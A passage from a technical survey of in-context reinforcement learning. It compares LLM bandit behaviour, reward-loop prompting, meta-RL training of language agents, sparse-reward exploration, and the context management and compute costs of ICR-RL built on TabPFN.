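With the basic prompt, GPT-4 often settled on an inferior button early and never came back to the best one. When it answered with a probability for each button, it kept pressing all of them at similar rates. The only combination of model and prompt that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of averages computed by a program. In a longer test of 200 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in 3% of runs when given the averages and in 12% when given the raw list of results instead. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most GPT-4 prompts only 10 times, so the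 percentages for individual prompts are rough.

These models date from 2023, and some newer ones do better. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three models on a bandit whose options always paid 75, 50 and 25. The prompt again gave the averages, but the researchers varied the options' names. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Random choices average 0.5.

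| Agent | Random strings as names | Best option named "Highest" | Worst option named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the options had random strings as names, only the rewards could identify the best one, so Qwen and Gemini must have used the rewards. But a misleading name made Qwen and OLMo choose badly most of the time, even though trying each option once would have shown that the name was misleading. Gemini was less affected by misleading names, but its regret rose to 0.56 on a clothing recommendation task where its general knowledge favoured the wrong item.

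The models' exploration also depended on the sign of the rewards. Subtracting 100 from every reward made them explore much more, although it doesn't change which option is best. Austin and colleagues suggest that a reward's effect depends on how it compares with the scale learned from the training text. A warning about misleading names usually helped when the names were misleading. Each condition had only 10 runs. The fixed rewards also remove the noise that made the 2024 bandit difficult, so comparing the two studies doesn't show progress on the same problem.

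### Repeated attempts at harder tasks

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues applied the loop to puzzles, writing, science experiments and mathematics. They alternated between prompting the model for a response unlike any earlier attempt and prompting it for one that would earn a higher reward.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers arithmetically to make 24. GPT-4.1 proposed the solutions and also supplied the rewards, by rating whether 24 was still reachable after each step. It solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. It solved 49% with 50 independent attempts, 47% with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers, and 44% with Reflexion, in which it writes notes on what went wrong.

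The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, the best return averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. On the AIME mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B improved from 22.5% to 46.7%, but Self-Refine reached 43.3%, a difference of one problem in 30. With the model's reasoning mode on, Self-Refine scored higher, 83.3% to 80%. The contest rewards came from a judge model that had the correct answers, and Self-Refine did not use those answers.

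In control experiments by Song and colleagues, performance fell when they set all rewards to zero, kept only the last three attempts, or asked for different answers without giving any rewards. The last result suggests that the improvement involves more than trying a wider variety of answers.

In the most informative test of the reward loop, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's text that it reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 and Reflexion scored 0.46, while the reward loop reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the rewards must have guided it. However, this measure doesn't penalise extra text, so some of the overlap may have come from writing longer abstracts.

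### Reward, resampling and prior knowledge

The controls of Kwon and colleagues suggest the opposite, since most of the improvement remained when rewards were inverted, random or missing. In later experiments that help explain why, they gave Qwen3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs for a problem and counted how many new programs had the same structure as one of the ten.

| Prompt | New programs matching an earlier one |
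|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% |
| Earlier programs without rewards | 34.3% |
| Earlier programs with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Every earlier program marked as a failure | About 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction not to repeat | About 30% |

Showing the model the programs made it copy them, and low rewards or direct instructions did little to stop it. True rewards raised the copying rate for the best program from 1.8% to 3.0% and lowered it for the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. Position mattered far more than reward, since moving the best program to the end of the list raised its rate to 13.2%.

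Kwon and colleagues also compared a history built up over many rounds with independent attempts at the same task. The history was no more useful on programming problems, with average scores of 0.245 and 0.250, and less useful on ScienceWorld. Shuffling the middle of each recorded attempt did no harm, but attempts at a different task were much less helpful. The model therefore seems to benefit from seeing plausible pieces of a solution, even out of order.

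They found that true rewards beat both inverted and random ones in only 14 of 360 cases, but this probably understates the effect of reward because ties counted against the true rewards. If rewards had no effect and ties were rare, true rewards would still do best in at least a third of the 147 cases where the context helped. A count of only 14 implies many ties, perhaps because the model solved some problems equally well under all three conditions.

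The two studies also used different models and prompts. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B, and its prompts contained more attempts, with separate rewards for individual steps in the Game of 24. Song and colleagues removed rewards or set them to zero, but did not measure performance with inverted or random rewards. They found that 29% of the attention heads they examined in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward labels, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This shows that the labels affect the model's internal processing, which Kwon and colleagues also accept, but it does not show that the labels improve its answers.

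Most of the gain on familiar tasks, such as short programming problems, therefore probably comes from prior knowledge and extra attempts. Rewards matter more when they contain information the model can't get elsewhere, as with the randomly named options and the unseen abstracts. Kwon and colleagues tested no model above 100 billion parameters, and larger ones may use rewards better.

### Tuning Llama 3.1 with DQN

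Gradient training can teach a language model to make better use of its history. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict Q-values on FrozenLake. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small adapter, a set of numbers that rescale the network's internal values.

A conventional RL agent generated the training data on 250 maps. Each context contained 20 to 40 episodes from one map, then switched to another map without notice. The model read tile numbers, moves and rewards as text and predicted the Q-value of each move, with Bellman targets as labels. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the episodes, so the model couldn't learn by copying an agent's gradual progress, as models do in Algorithm Distillation. It had to use the episodes to infer where the holes and the goal were.

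On 50 new maps, the agent at first reached the goal about 10% of the time, and its average reward then rose by about 900%. The increase overstates how much the agent learned, because part of it came from the evaluation phasing out forced random moves over the first 20 episodes.

A change of map halfway through a run gives better evidence. After 30 episodes, when the random phase was over, Rentschler and Roberts switched to a new map without telling the agent. Its reward dropped, then recovered almost to the earlier level. The model saw only tile numbers, so it needed the rewards to find out which tile was the new goal. In another test, the context held two crossing paths, one leading to the goal and one to a hole. The agent combined the useful parts of both in all five trials.

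The agent also improved on maps larger than those in training, though by less. Its main weakness was exploration. It avoided holes but often walked in loops until time ran out, and without the forced random moves it settled into poor routes. Rentschler and Roberts suggested rewarding actions for their effect on later episodes, which their training did not do.

### Training across episodes

RL² already used such an objective, and several groups have since applied it to language models. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives Qwen3-4B three attempts at each task and has it write a reflection after each failure. An attempt gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt, so a failed first attempt gets a credit of 0.6 if the second earns 1. Compared with ordinary RL training on the same number of attempts, LaMer raised success by 11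 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

ORBIT tests whether the skill carries over to different games. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played three episodes of the same hidden task, such as guessing the same secret word, with all earlier episodes in its context. The training reward was the number of episodes it won, so, as with RL², the model could win more episodes overall by using the first to gather information. They trained the models with GRPO for only 100 updates.

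The test games were Maze, where the agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, where it has three guesses per episode to find a three-digit code. The table shows the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model in the third episode. The middle column is for a version trained on the same games one episode at a time.

| Game | Untrained on games | Single-episode RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
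| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Mastermind resembles the training game Wordle, which also marks which symbols are correct and which are in the wrong place. But single-episode RL also trained on Wordle and made the model worse at Mastermind, so practice with similar feedback doesn't explain ORBIT's gain. There was still plenty of room for improvement. The code has only 120 possibilities and stays the same across episodes, so an ideal player would almost always know it by the third episode.

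After a failed first episode, the ORBIT model visited 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for the model trained with single-episode RL and 1.64 for the original model. Most of the extra exploration therefore came from RL training in general, and ORBIT's larger advantage in Mastermind probably comes from how it uses what it has found.

Larger models gained more, mainly in the later episodes. Averaged over both games, the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 had no special training for this. Lin and colleagues compared model sizes using the checkpoint with the highest third-episode success on the test games, which favours their models somewhat. They limited each task to three episodes because of the model's context length, so they did not test whether ORBIT keeps improving over dozens of attempts.

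Later work changes what the model learns from. *MAGE* (2026) adds other players and reports that its agents adapt to opponents they had not met in training. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to write reflections on a few attempts, and the reflections improved performance on new types of tasks in household and dungeon simulations. Reflections may also avoid the copying problem. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the earlier programs with a written reflection, only about 12% of new programs matched an earlier one.

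ORBIT's results don't show how much its models learn from reward rather than from other observations. In Maze, the visible walls give an agent most of the information it needs, as does the feedback on each guess in Mastermind. Repeating the tests with false rewards would separate these two kinds of learning, but Lin and colleagues did not do this.

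## Sparse rewards

Most of the methods so far learn from differences between rewards, and when rewards are sparse, an agent may see no differences for a long time. For example, an agent might have to cross a corridor of 20 squares. In each square, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode with a reward of 0. Only the step out of the last square gives a reward of 1. The correct action varies between squares without a pattern, so always choosing the same one doesn't work.

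An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes. In 250 episodes, the length of the main ICR-RL experiments, its chance of receiving the reward even once would be about 1 in 4,200.

The corridor is easy, however, for an agent that also learns from transitions. If an action has ended the episode in a square once, it always will, so the other action is correct there. The agent guesses wrong in about 10 of the 20 squares, and each wrong guess ends an episode, so on average it reaches the end in its 11th episode.

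### What each method receives before the first success

With evolution strategies, every perturbed policy has a return of 0, so the weights don't change. Ranking the returns can make this worse, because if the program breaks ties arbitrarily, equal returns get different ranks and the weights change randomly.

Before the first success, every Bellman target in nearest-neighbour Q-learning and FQI is $0 + \gamma \times 0 = 0$, whether the action moved the agent forward or ended the episode. The methods differ only after that success. FQI carries the reward back through all 20 squares in 20 rounds, without the agent taking another step in the corridor. MFEC stores the full return for every square at once. Tabular Q-learning moves the reward back one square per success, so it needs about two million episodes.

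RL² gets no signal in its outer loop because every trial has a total reward of 0. Very large batches help a little. A random episode in the corridor lasts two steps on average, so with the 250,000 steps per update that Duan and colleagues used, about one update in nine would contain a success. If the corridor had 40 squares, even 10,000 such updates would probably contain none. Adding easier training tasks works much better, since a random agent finishes a three-square corridor one time in eight.

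Algorithm Distillation needs source agents that have succeeded, as they had in the Dark Room tasks. Otherwise its histories contain only random behaviour, and the transformer learns to act randomly. Even if every source agent eventually reached the end of its corridor, nearly all of each history would come from before that point, so the transformer would probably still start by acting randomly in a new corridor. Adding RL objectives, as Tarasov and colleagues did, helps the transformer learn more from poor histories, but it can't recover a reward that no history contains.

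TabQL depends on its DQN in the same way. The longest warm-up Liu and colleagues list is 80,000 steps, which would give the DQN about 40,000 random episodes and a 4% chance of a single success.

Sparse rewards are less of a problem for OmniRL during training than on a new task. AnyMDP makes valuable states rare, but the oracle uses their locations to supply the best action at every step, even if the behaviour policy never reaches the reward. A new task has no oracle, so the agent must find the reward itself. In principle, a network could learn to do this well by training on many corridors where one of two actions at each square ends the episode. Whenever an action has ended an episode, the oracle's label for that square is the other action, so the network could learn to switch after one mistake. However, OmniRL was trained on different tasks, and it needed suitable reward shaping even on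 small grids.

### Separating exploration from inference

DQN with random exploration fails in the corridor as well. Before the first reward, its preferred actions are arbitrary, so its chance of success per episode, averaged over all possible corridors, is still one in 1,048,576 at any exploration rate.

Random exploration can also stop the agent from finishing a route it has already learned. ICR-RL starts with an exploration rate of 0.7 on two of its three tasks. At that rate, each step is correct with probability 0.65, so an agent that has learned the whole route finishes it about once in 5,500 episodes. At the final rate of 0.1, it finishes in 36% of episodes.

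*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar problem. The agent crosses an $N \times N$ grid, moving down one row and either left or right at each step. It reaches a chest only if it moves right every time. The chest contains either a treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$. Each step to the right carries a small penalty. The table shows how long different kinds of exploration take with $N = 20$.

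| Exploration | Episodes to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| None (always take the best-looking action) | Probably never |
| Try actions only for immediate reward or information | Probably never |
| Random deviations, as in DQN | On the order of a million |
| Assume the best outcome not yet ruled out | At most 20 |
| Act on a randomly drawn plausible value function | About 40 or fewer on average |

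The last two work because the agent keeps heading for the chest over many steps. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration.

A better regression model is no substitute for effective exploration. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows that *least-squares value iteration*, a close relative of FQI, needs exponentially many episodes on a long chain of states when it explores randomly, whichever features the regression uses. ICR-RL combines FQI with the same kind of exploration, so it would still fail in the corridor even if a perfect regression model replaced TabPFN.

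When rewards are sparse, an agent can fail to learn even with perfect inference about the task. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated cheetah trained to find out whether running forwards or backwards was rewarded. It received no reward for running until it was more than 5 units from its starting point. In one experiment, the agent received the exact probability that each direction was the rewarded one at every step, so it had nothing to infer. Its average return was −3.0. With a bonus for exploration during training, the return rose to 824.

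An in-context method can fail on a sparse-reward task for reasons unrelated to its inference. A more informative test would give every method the same successful episode and compare what each one does next.

### What ICR-RL's shaped rewards reveal

Schiff and colleagues avoided the exploration problem in their main experiments by writing a denser reward for each task. In CartPole, the standard reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The shaped reward depends on the cart's position $x$ and the pole's angle $\theta$:

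$$r = 2 - \frac{|x|}{2.4} - \frac{|\theta|}{12^\circ}$$

The reward is 2 when the cart is centred and the pole upright, and it decreases as either approaches its limit. The agent can therefore learn from the formula which state to aim for, and from the reward at each step whether it is getting closer.

In MountainCar, the standard reward is −1 per step until the car reaches a flag on a hill. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The shaped reward uses its position $x$ and velocity $v$:

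$$r = \frac{x + 1.2}{1.8} + 10\,|v| - 1$$

A car standing still near the bottom of the valley gets a reward of −0.61 per step, while one passing the same point at full speed gets 0.09. Speed counts in both directions, so the agent gets a higher reward for reversing quickly, which is the part of the solution that is hard to discover.

Acrobot also has a standard reward of −1 per step, until the tip of the two-link arm rises more than one link's length above the pivot. The shaped reward is the height of the tip, calculated from the two joint angles:

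$$r = -\cos\theta_1 - \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

The shaped reward is the height of the arm's tip, which runs from −2 when the arm hangs down to 2 when it points straight up. The standard task uses the same height to decide when the agent has succeeded, so shaping turns a pass-or-fail test into a continuous measure of progress. Shaping also changes the task slightly, because an agent that could hold the tip just below the required height would collect more shaped reward than one that finished.

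The equivalent in the corridor would be a reward of 0.05 for every square, which would reveal the correct action the first time the agent tried it. ICR-RL's performance against DQN is therefore evidence that its regression can keep up when rewards are informative. DQN had the same shaped rewards, so neither method had to solve a hard exploration problem. The first version of the paper suggested that gradient-free methods could be more robust when rewards are sparse, but its experiments also used shaped rewards. The revised version acknowledges that this reliance on shaping suggests the method struggles with sparse rewards more than specialised exploration methods do.

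### The sparse CartPole test

The revised paper adds one test with sparse rewards, on CartPole. With identical hyperparameters, TabICL learned well and clearly beat TabPFN.

Schiff and colleagues don't define "sparse" and only contrast it with the "smoothed" rewards of their other experiments. They most likely mean CartPole's standard reward of 1 per step. This reward is sparse in a different sense from the corridor's. Returns differ from the start because some random attempts last longer than others, but every step earns the same reward until the pole falls.

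The other possible meaning is a single reward for balancing the pole until the time limit. Random actions would almost never earn it, and neither regression model would have anything to learn from until the first success. TabICL's strong learning curve therefore favours the first meaning. If that is right, the test shows that the choice of regression model matters when rewards are uniform, but it provides little evidence about exploration.

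### Three possible causes

Three features of ICR-RL could make sparse rewards harder for it. The explanations below are inferences from the published algorithm and settings, and Schiff and colleagues did not test them.

With its published settings, ICR-RL runs only 10 rounds of FQI, too few to propagate a reward through the whole corridor. Even if the context already contains a successful episode, ten rounds of exact updates give nonzero values only to the last ten squares. In the first ten, both actions still have a value of zero, so an agent that breaks ties at random gets through them in about one of every 1,024 episodes. The 60 rounds of the first version would have been enough.

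With a reward of 1 per step in CartPole, ten rounds give a value of 9.56 to every state that is at least ten steps from a fall, so a pole that will fall in 11 steps gets the same value as one that is perfectly balanced. The shaped reward would distinguish them immediately.

ICR-RL adds an episode to its context only if the return beats the 95th percentile of earlier returns. In the corridor, every return is 0 until the first success, so until then the context contains only the initial random episode. ICR-RL discards the failures that show which actions end the episode. This is a fault of the method itself, separate from its random exploration.

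The first success enters the context, but once more than 5% of past returns equal 1, the threshold is also 1 and the rule rejects every later success. This does no harm in the corridor, where all successes follow the same route, but it could exclude new routes in a task that has several. A context made almost entirely of successes also has few examples of wrong actions, so the model may predict a similar value for the untried action in each square.

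In CartPole with the standard reward, successful episodes have equal returns only when the agent balances the pole until the time limit. The rule could therefore limit late improvement, but it can't explain a slow start. With shaped rewards, returns are rarely equal.

TabPFN subtracts the mean of its labels and divides by their standard deviation, which magnifies noise when all the rewards are equal. The only variation is then the noise of up to 0.0001 that ICR-RL adds to the rewards. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.000029, so rewards of 0.00002 and 0.00008 become −1.04 and 1.04, and the labels vary as much as meaningful ones.

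A good regression model might treat the pattern as noise and predict the average, but even a tiny difference between two predictions decides the greedy action. In the corridor, the context doesn't change before the first success, so the arbitrary choice of greedy action in each square doesn't change either. If the greedy action in the first square is wrong, an agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 gets past that square in only 5% of episodes.

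The noise matters much less after a success, because the label of 1 increases the standard deviation so much that the noise is less than a thousandth of it. Under the standard CartPole reward, the noise dominates only the first set of labels. In the next round, the steps on which the pole falls have labels about 1 lower than the rest.

Both models used the same number of iterations, percentile rule and added noise, so none of these causes alone can explain TabICL's advantage. The models must respond differently to the resulting labels. The short horizon is the most plausible general handicap, because it persists after the agent has found the reward. Repeating the test with 60 or 100 rounds would show how much it matters.

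### Exploration bonuses during meta-training

HyperX, by Zintgraf and colleagues, adds two bonuses to the reward during meta-training. The first is for unfamiliar combinations of a state and the agent's belief about the task. To measure unfamiliarity, HyperX trains one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error is large for combinations the agent has rarely encountered. The second bonus is for situations where the agent's model of the task predicts rewards or transitions badly. HyperX includes it because the agent's beliefs early in training are too inaccurate for the first bonus to be useful. Both bonuses fade out during training.

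A test with three rooms shows why beliefs matter. Three hidden goals give rewards of 1, 10 and 100, but the second and third give theirs only after the agent has found the goal before. The first and third are in the middle room and the second is in an outer room. An agent without a bonus stayed at the first goal. An agent with a bonus only for new states found the second goal but had no incentive to return to the familiar middle room. HyperX found all three because discovering the second goal changed its beliefs, so the middle room counted as new again.

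On the cheetah task, HyperX had to infer the rewarded direction for itself.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| RL² with a bonus for new states | 463 |
| RL² with a bonus for new combinations of state and memory | 477 |
| HyperX | 819.6 |

A novelty bonus should also help in the corridor, because it would reward the agent for each new square it reached. But not every sparse task needs one. VariBAD, which HyperX extends, had already solved sparse versions of a robot-arm benchmark and a navigation task without bonuses.

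### First-Explore and relabelled goals

Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. After training, it tests how many exploratory episodes to play before switching to the exploiting policy, and uses the number that gives the highest total reward. Besides bandits, they tested it on two tasks in which exploration lowers reward at first. In Dark Treasure Rooms, an agent that sees only its coordinates searches for hidden objects that give rewards between −4 and 2, a third of them positive. In Ray Maze, each of three visible objects has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1.

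| Method | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | −0.2 | 0.07 |

The best possible score in Ray Maze is at most 0.64, so First-Explore did well, while HyperX's bonuses couldn't overcome the penalties for exploring. These tasks penalize exploration, whereas the corridor provides no feedback. The exploiting policy can't improve there before the first success, so the exploring policy gets no credit. Credit also depends only on the next attempt, so discovering one correct action out of 20 gets no credit. Norman and Clune think a suitable series of gradually harder tasks would let the method solve difficult sparse-reward problems, but they have not tested this.

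Relabelling turns failed attempts into a series of increasingly difficult tasks. If an agent gets only as far as square 7, the program can store the episode as a success at the task of reaching square 7. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) calls this an implicit curriculum, because random behaviour can reach the first relabelled goals, and later ones are closer to the real goal. Grigsby and colleagues apply relabelling to AMAGO by recording the rewards for every possible goal during each attempt, which lets them relabel whole sequences of goals. This method works only if tasks consist of goals that a program can check with simple rules.

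### Exploration with a frozen model

These remedies change meta-training, so they can't help a model like TabPFN that has no RL training. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior* (Berkes, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPICE, which instead explores during the new task. SPICE learns a prior over Q-values from an ensemble of networks, updates it with the transitions in the context, and favours actions whose values could still be high.

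Another option is to randomise the value function. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) combined this approach with neural networks, and the resulting agent learned exponentially faster than random deviations allow. The 2017 method has a similar effect. It fits the regression to randomly perturbed data, so each fit gives a different plausible value function.

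ICR-RL already perturbs its rewards, but the noise is tiny, and the model keeps the same context until a new episode qualifies for inclusion. Larger noise, redrawn before every episode, might produce deep exploration without gradient updates. ICR-RL would also have to keep failed episodes in its context, because they show which actions the agent can rule out.

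## Limited context and the cost of inference

Keeping failed episodes would use up space in ICR-RL's context, which holds a limited number of transitions. In the first version of their paper, Schiff and colleagues argued that limited context constrains every in-context RL method, and that none had dealt with how to keep learning once the context is full.

### When a full context stops learning

An in-context policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$ can change only if its context $C$ changes. If the agent fills the context and then never changes it, its policy stays fixed. The argument is therefore correct for an agent with a frozen context.

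Algorithm Distillation avoids this by dropping its oldest transitions to make room for new ones. The transformer continues from the level of play in its context, so its recent actions still reflect some of what it learned from the dropped episodes. This helps explain how it could learn near-optimal behaviour with a window of only two to four episodes.

ICR-RL can't pass on knowledge in this way, because it recomputes all its labels from the stored rewards whenever the context changes. If the only transition into the corridor's goal drops out of the context, every target returns to zero at the next relabelling. DQN also discards old transitions, but its weights keep some of what it learned from them.

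RL² and OmniRL compress their history into a fixed-size memory, so a history of any length fits, but they can forget parts of it. Zighem and Vie point out that vanishing and exploding gradients limit how far back a recurrent network learns to retain information, whatever its size. OmniRL needed extra training on sequences of 512,000 steps to handle long histories. Zighem and Vie's table of counts and averages does not fill up or forget, but it is practical only for small, finite MDPs.

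The claim about all in-context methods is therefore too broad. In the current version of the paper, Schiff and colleagues still write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method had addressed a full context, although they mention that some methods keep only the latest transitions. They object that this sliding window can discard the agent's best episodes. Zighem and Vie add that truncation risks losing the early exploratory phase, which carries the most information about the task.

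### Four replacement rules

Schiff and colleagues tested four ways to fit a new episode of $L$ transitions into a full context:

- Latest episodes: add the new episode and drop the oldest transitions.
- De-duplication by distance: find the pairs of stored transitions that are most alike and drop the older member of each, until there is room for the episode.
- De-duplication by embedding: do the same, but compare the transformer's internal representations of the transitions.
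- Reward variance: split the stored episodes at their median return. If the new return is above the 95th percentile of the better half, replace the worst episode in that half. If it is below the 5th percentile of the worse half, replace the best episode in that half. Otherwise discard the new episode.

The reward-variance rule is designed to keep both clear successes and clear failures. It also keeps every episode until the context is full, so in the corridor it would at first keep the failures that show which actions to avoid.

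De-duplication by distance represents each transition as $x = (s, \text{onehot}(a))$ and measures the Euclidean distance $\|x_n - x_m\|$ between pairs of transitions. Suppose a MountainCar agent has stored four transitions, all near the bottom of the valley.

| Transition | Position | Velocity | Push | Nearest earlier transition | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.06 | Right | None | None |
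| 2 | −0.50 | 0.06 | Right | 1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.06 | Right | 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.06 | Left | 2 | 1.41 |

The rule frees one place by dropping transition 1, which is nearly identical to transition 2. It keeps transition 4 because a different action adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the distance.

To free two places, the rule also drops transition 2, because transition 3 is only 0.12 away. But the car is moving right in transition 2 and left in transition 3, which makes a large difference in this task. The context then has no example of pushing right while moving right. Rescaling the velocity would reduce this problem. The rule also does not use rewards, so it can delete a transition with an unusual reward if a similar state and action are already stored.

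### A smaller context

De-duplication by distance nevertheless learned best after the context filled up, and it kept improving for hundreds of episodes. Schiff and colleagues say in one place that the other rules improve continually and in another that they fail in later episodes. In the current version of the paper, they call keeping the latest episodes the worst strategy for continued learning, but in the first version they did not rank it last.

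With a good replacement rule, a context of 512 transitions performed on par with one of 8,096. In MountainCar, where an episode lasts up to 200 steps, the smaller context holds about two and a half full-length episodes and the larger about 40. But in a separate test on MountainCar, the largest context did best, so the smaller one may not always be enough.

Good context management also cut the running time by nearly 40%. Reducing the context from 8,096 to 512 transitions cuts the number of comparisons between stored rows by a factor of 250. If the 40% refers to these two sizes, most of the running time must come from something other than these comparisons, such as the overhead of calling the model at every step.

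### The arithmetic of one decision

ICR-RL runs a network with 11 million weights, much larger than DQN's. Schiff and colleagues don't state the size of their DQN network, but with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common choice for such tasks, it would have about 4,500 weights on MountainCar.

A DQN update uses a batch of 64 transitions. Computing the targets takes one forward pass, the predictions take another, and backpropagation takes about as much computation as two more, for a total of about 1.1 million multiplications. For TabPFN, a rough estimate is one multiplication per weight for each row, leaving out the comparisons between rows. Relabelling processes every stored transition, plus three query rows per transition, one for each of the three actions.

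| Operation | Multiplications | Equivalent number of DQN updates |
|---|---|---|
| One DQN update | 1.1 million | 1 |
| One ICR-RL decision, context already processed | 33 million | 29 |
| One ICR-RL decision, 8,096 rows processed again | 89 billion | 79,000 |
| Ten rounds of relabelling, 512 rows | 225 billion | 200,000 |
| Ten rounds of relabelling, 8,096 rows | 3.6 trillion | 3.2 million |

Relabelling a full context of 8,096 transitions once takes about 60 times as much arithmetic as DQN's entire training in the MountainCar experiment, which consists of at most 50,000 updates. Even with 512 transitions, it takes four times as much. ICR-RL relabels only when an episode enters the context, but it has to make a decision at nearly every step.

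### Measured times

The difference in running time is smaller, because graphics processors do much of this arithmetic in parallel. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) timed single-row predictions on ten tables with 666 to 68,012 labelled rows. TabPFN-3 took 243 to 3,308 milliseconds and TabICLv2 took 102 to 1,412, depending on how much of the earlier computation the program stored. A tuned ensemble of conventional neural networks took 11 milliseconds.

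About a quarter of ICR-RL's actions on MountainCar are random, so up to 37,000 decisions need a prediction. At 243 milliseconds each, these predictions would take two and a half hours. If a DQN update takes 2 milliseconds, 50,000 updates would take less than two minutes. Two milliseconds is probably an overestimate, since *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) measured 0.30 to 0.57 milliseconds per prediction for a feedforward network with thousands of inputs.

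The estimate for ICR-RL is rough. Its tables have far fewer columns than those in the timing tests and its context starts small, but it used an older, slower model. TabPFN-2.5 was up to 2.3 times faster than that model, and TabPFN-3 is up to 20 times faster than TabPFN-2.5, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). Schiff and colleagues report running times only relative to their slowest configuration.

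Inference therefore uses more compute when the simulator is fast and the alternative is to train a small network, as in all three ICR-RL tasks. It could still use less overall if DQN needed about 90 or more tuning runs and ICR-RL needed none. It also makes sense when each step in the environment is slow or expensive, or when the alternative is to train an equally large transformer on every task. Chistyakov and colleagues estimate that pre-training this version of TabPFN took the equivalent of about 460 hours on an A100 processor, but this was done once for all users.

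Slow predictions are a bigger problem when the environment keeps changing during the computation. CartPole's simulator advances by 0.02 seconds per step, so a controller that needs 243 milliseconds would miss about 12 decisions on a real cart. Prior Labs offers a way to distil TabPFN-3 into a small network that predicts in under a millisecond, but this means training a new network whenever the context changes.

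### Caching

In TabPFN, the query rows attend to the labelled rows, but the labelled rows don't attend to the queries. A program can therefore cache the labelled rows' keys and values and reuse them for every query. With 50,000 labelled rows, caching made TabPFN-3's predictions 10 to 100 times faster. Prior Labs reports times of 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row with a cache, but these are for batches of 100 rows and one copy of the model instead of the usual eight. An agent in a single environment can't batch its decisions like this, because each state depends on the previous action.

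Caching works well while ICR-RL is acting, since the context and its labels stay the same until another episode qualifies. It helps less with relabelling because the labels are part of the stored rows, so each round needs a new cache, which takes about as long to build as an uncached prediction. In Li and colleagues' tests of TabPFN-3.5, rebuilding took 2 to 24 seconds, although their tables were very wide.

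TabQL benefits even less from caching, because it adds a newly labelled state at every step. A language model can append a token to its cache because earlier tokens don't attend to later ones. TabPFN's labelled rows all attend to one another, so a new row changes the representations of all the others. TabQL would have to rebuild the cache at every step or act on a slightly outdated context.

Compressing the cache can also change the predictions. TabPFN-3 stores its cache as 8-bit integers by default, and Chistyakov and colleagues found that this changed predicted probabilities by up to 0.14. For TabICLv2, the largest change was 0.015. If Q-values shifted by comparable amounts, the agent could pick a different action when two actions were close in value.

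### Linear attention

Schiff and colleagues suggest reducing the quadratic cost with linear attention, as in TabFlex. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of the queries, keys and values, leaving out the softmax allows the multiplications to be regrouped:

$$(QK^\top)V = Q(K^\top V)$$

The left side compares every query with every key, which takes about $N^2 d$ multiplications for $N$ rows and vectors of length $d$. The right side first combines the keys and values into a $d \times d$ matrix, which takes about $N d^2$. With 8,096 rows and $d = 64$, the right side needs about 127 times fewer multiplications.

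However, the matrix $K^\top V$ stays the same size no matter how many rows it summarises, so distinct transitions can become hard to tell apart, as they can in a recurrent memory. Schiff and colleagues report that TabFlex did not improve on TabPFN in ICR-RL.

Linear attention may also matter less with newer models. For TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs reports that running time grows quadratically above 128,000 rows, which is far more rows than ICR-RL has used. At 8,000 rows, a faster way to build and read the cache would probably help more than linear attention.

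### How large a table fits

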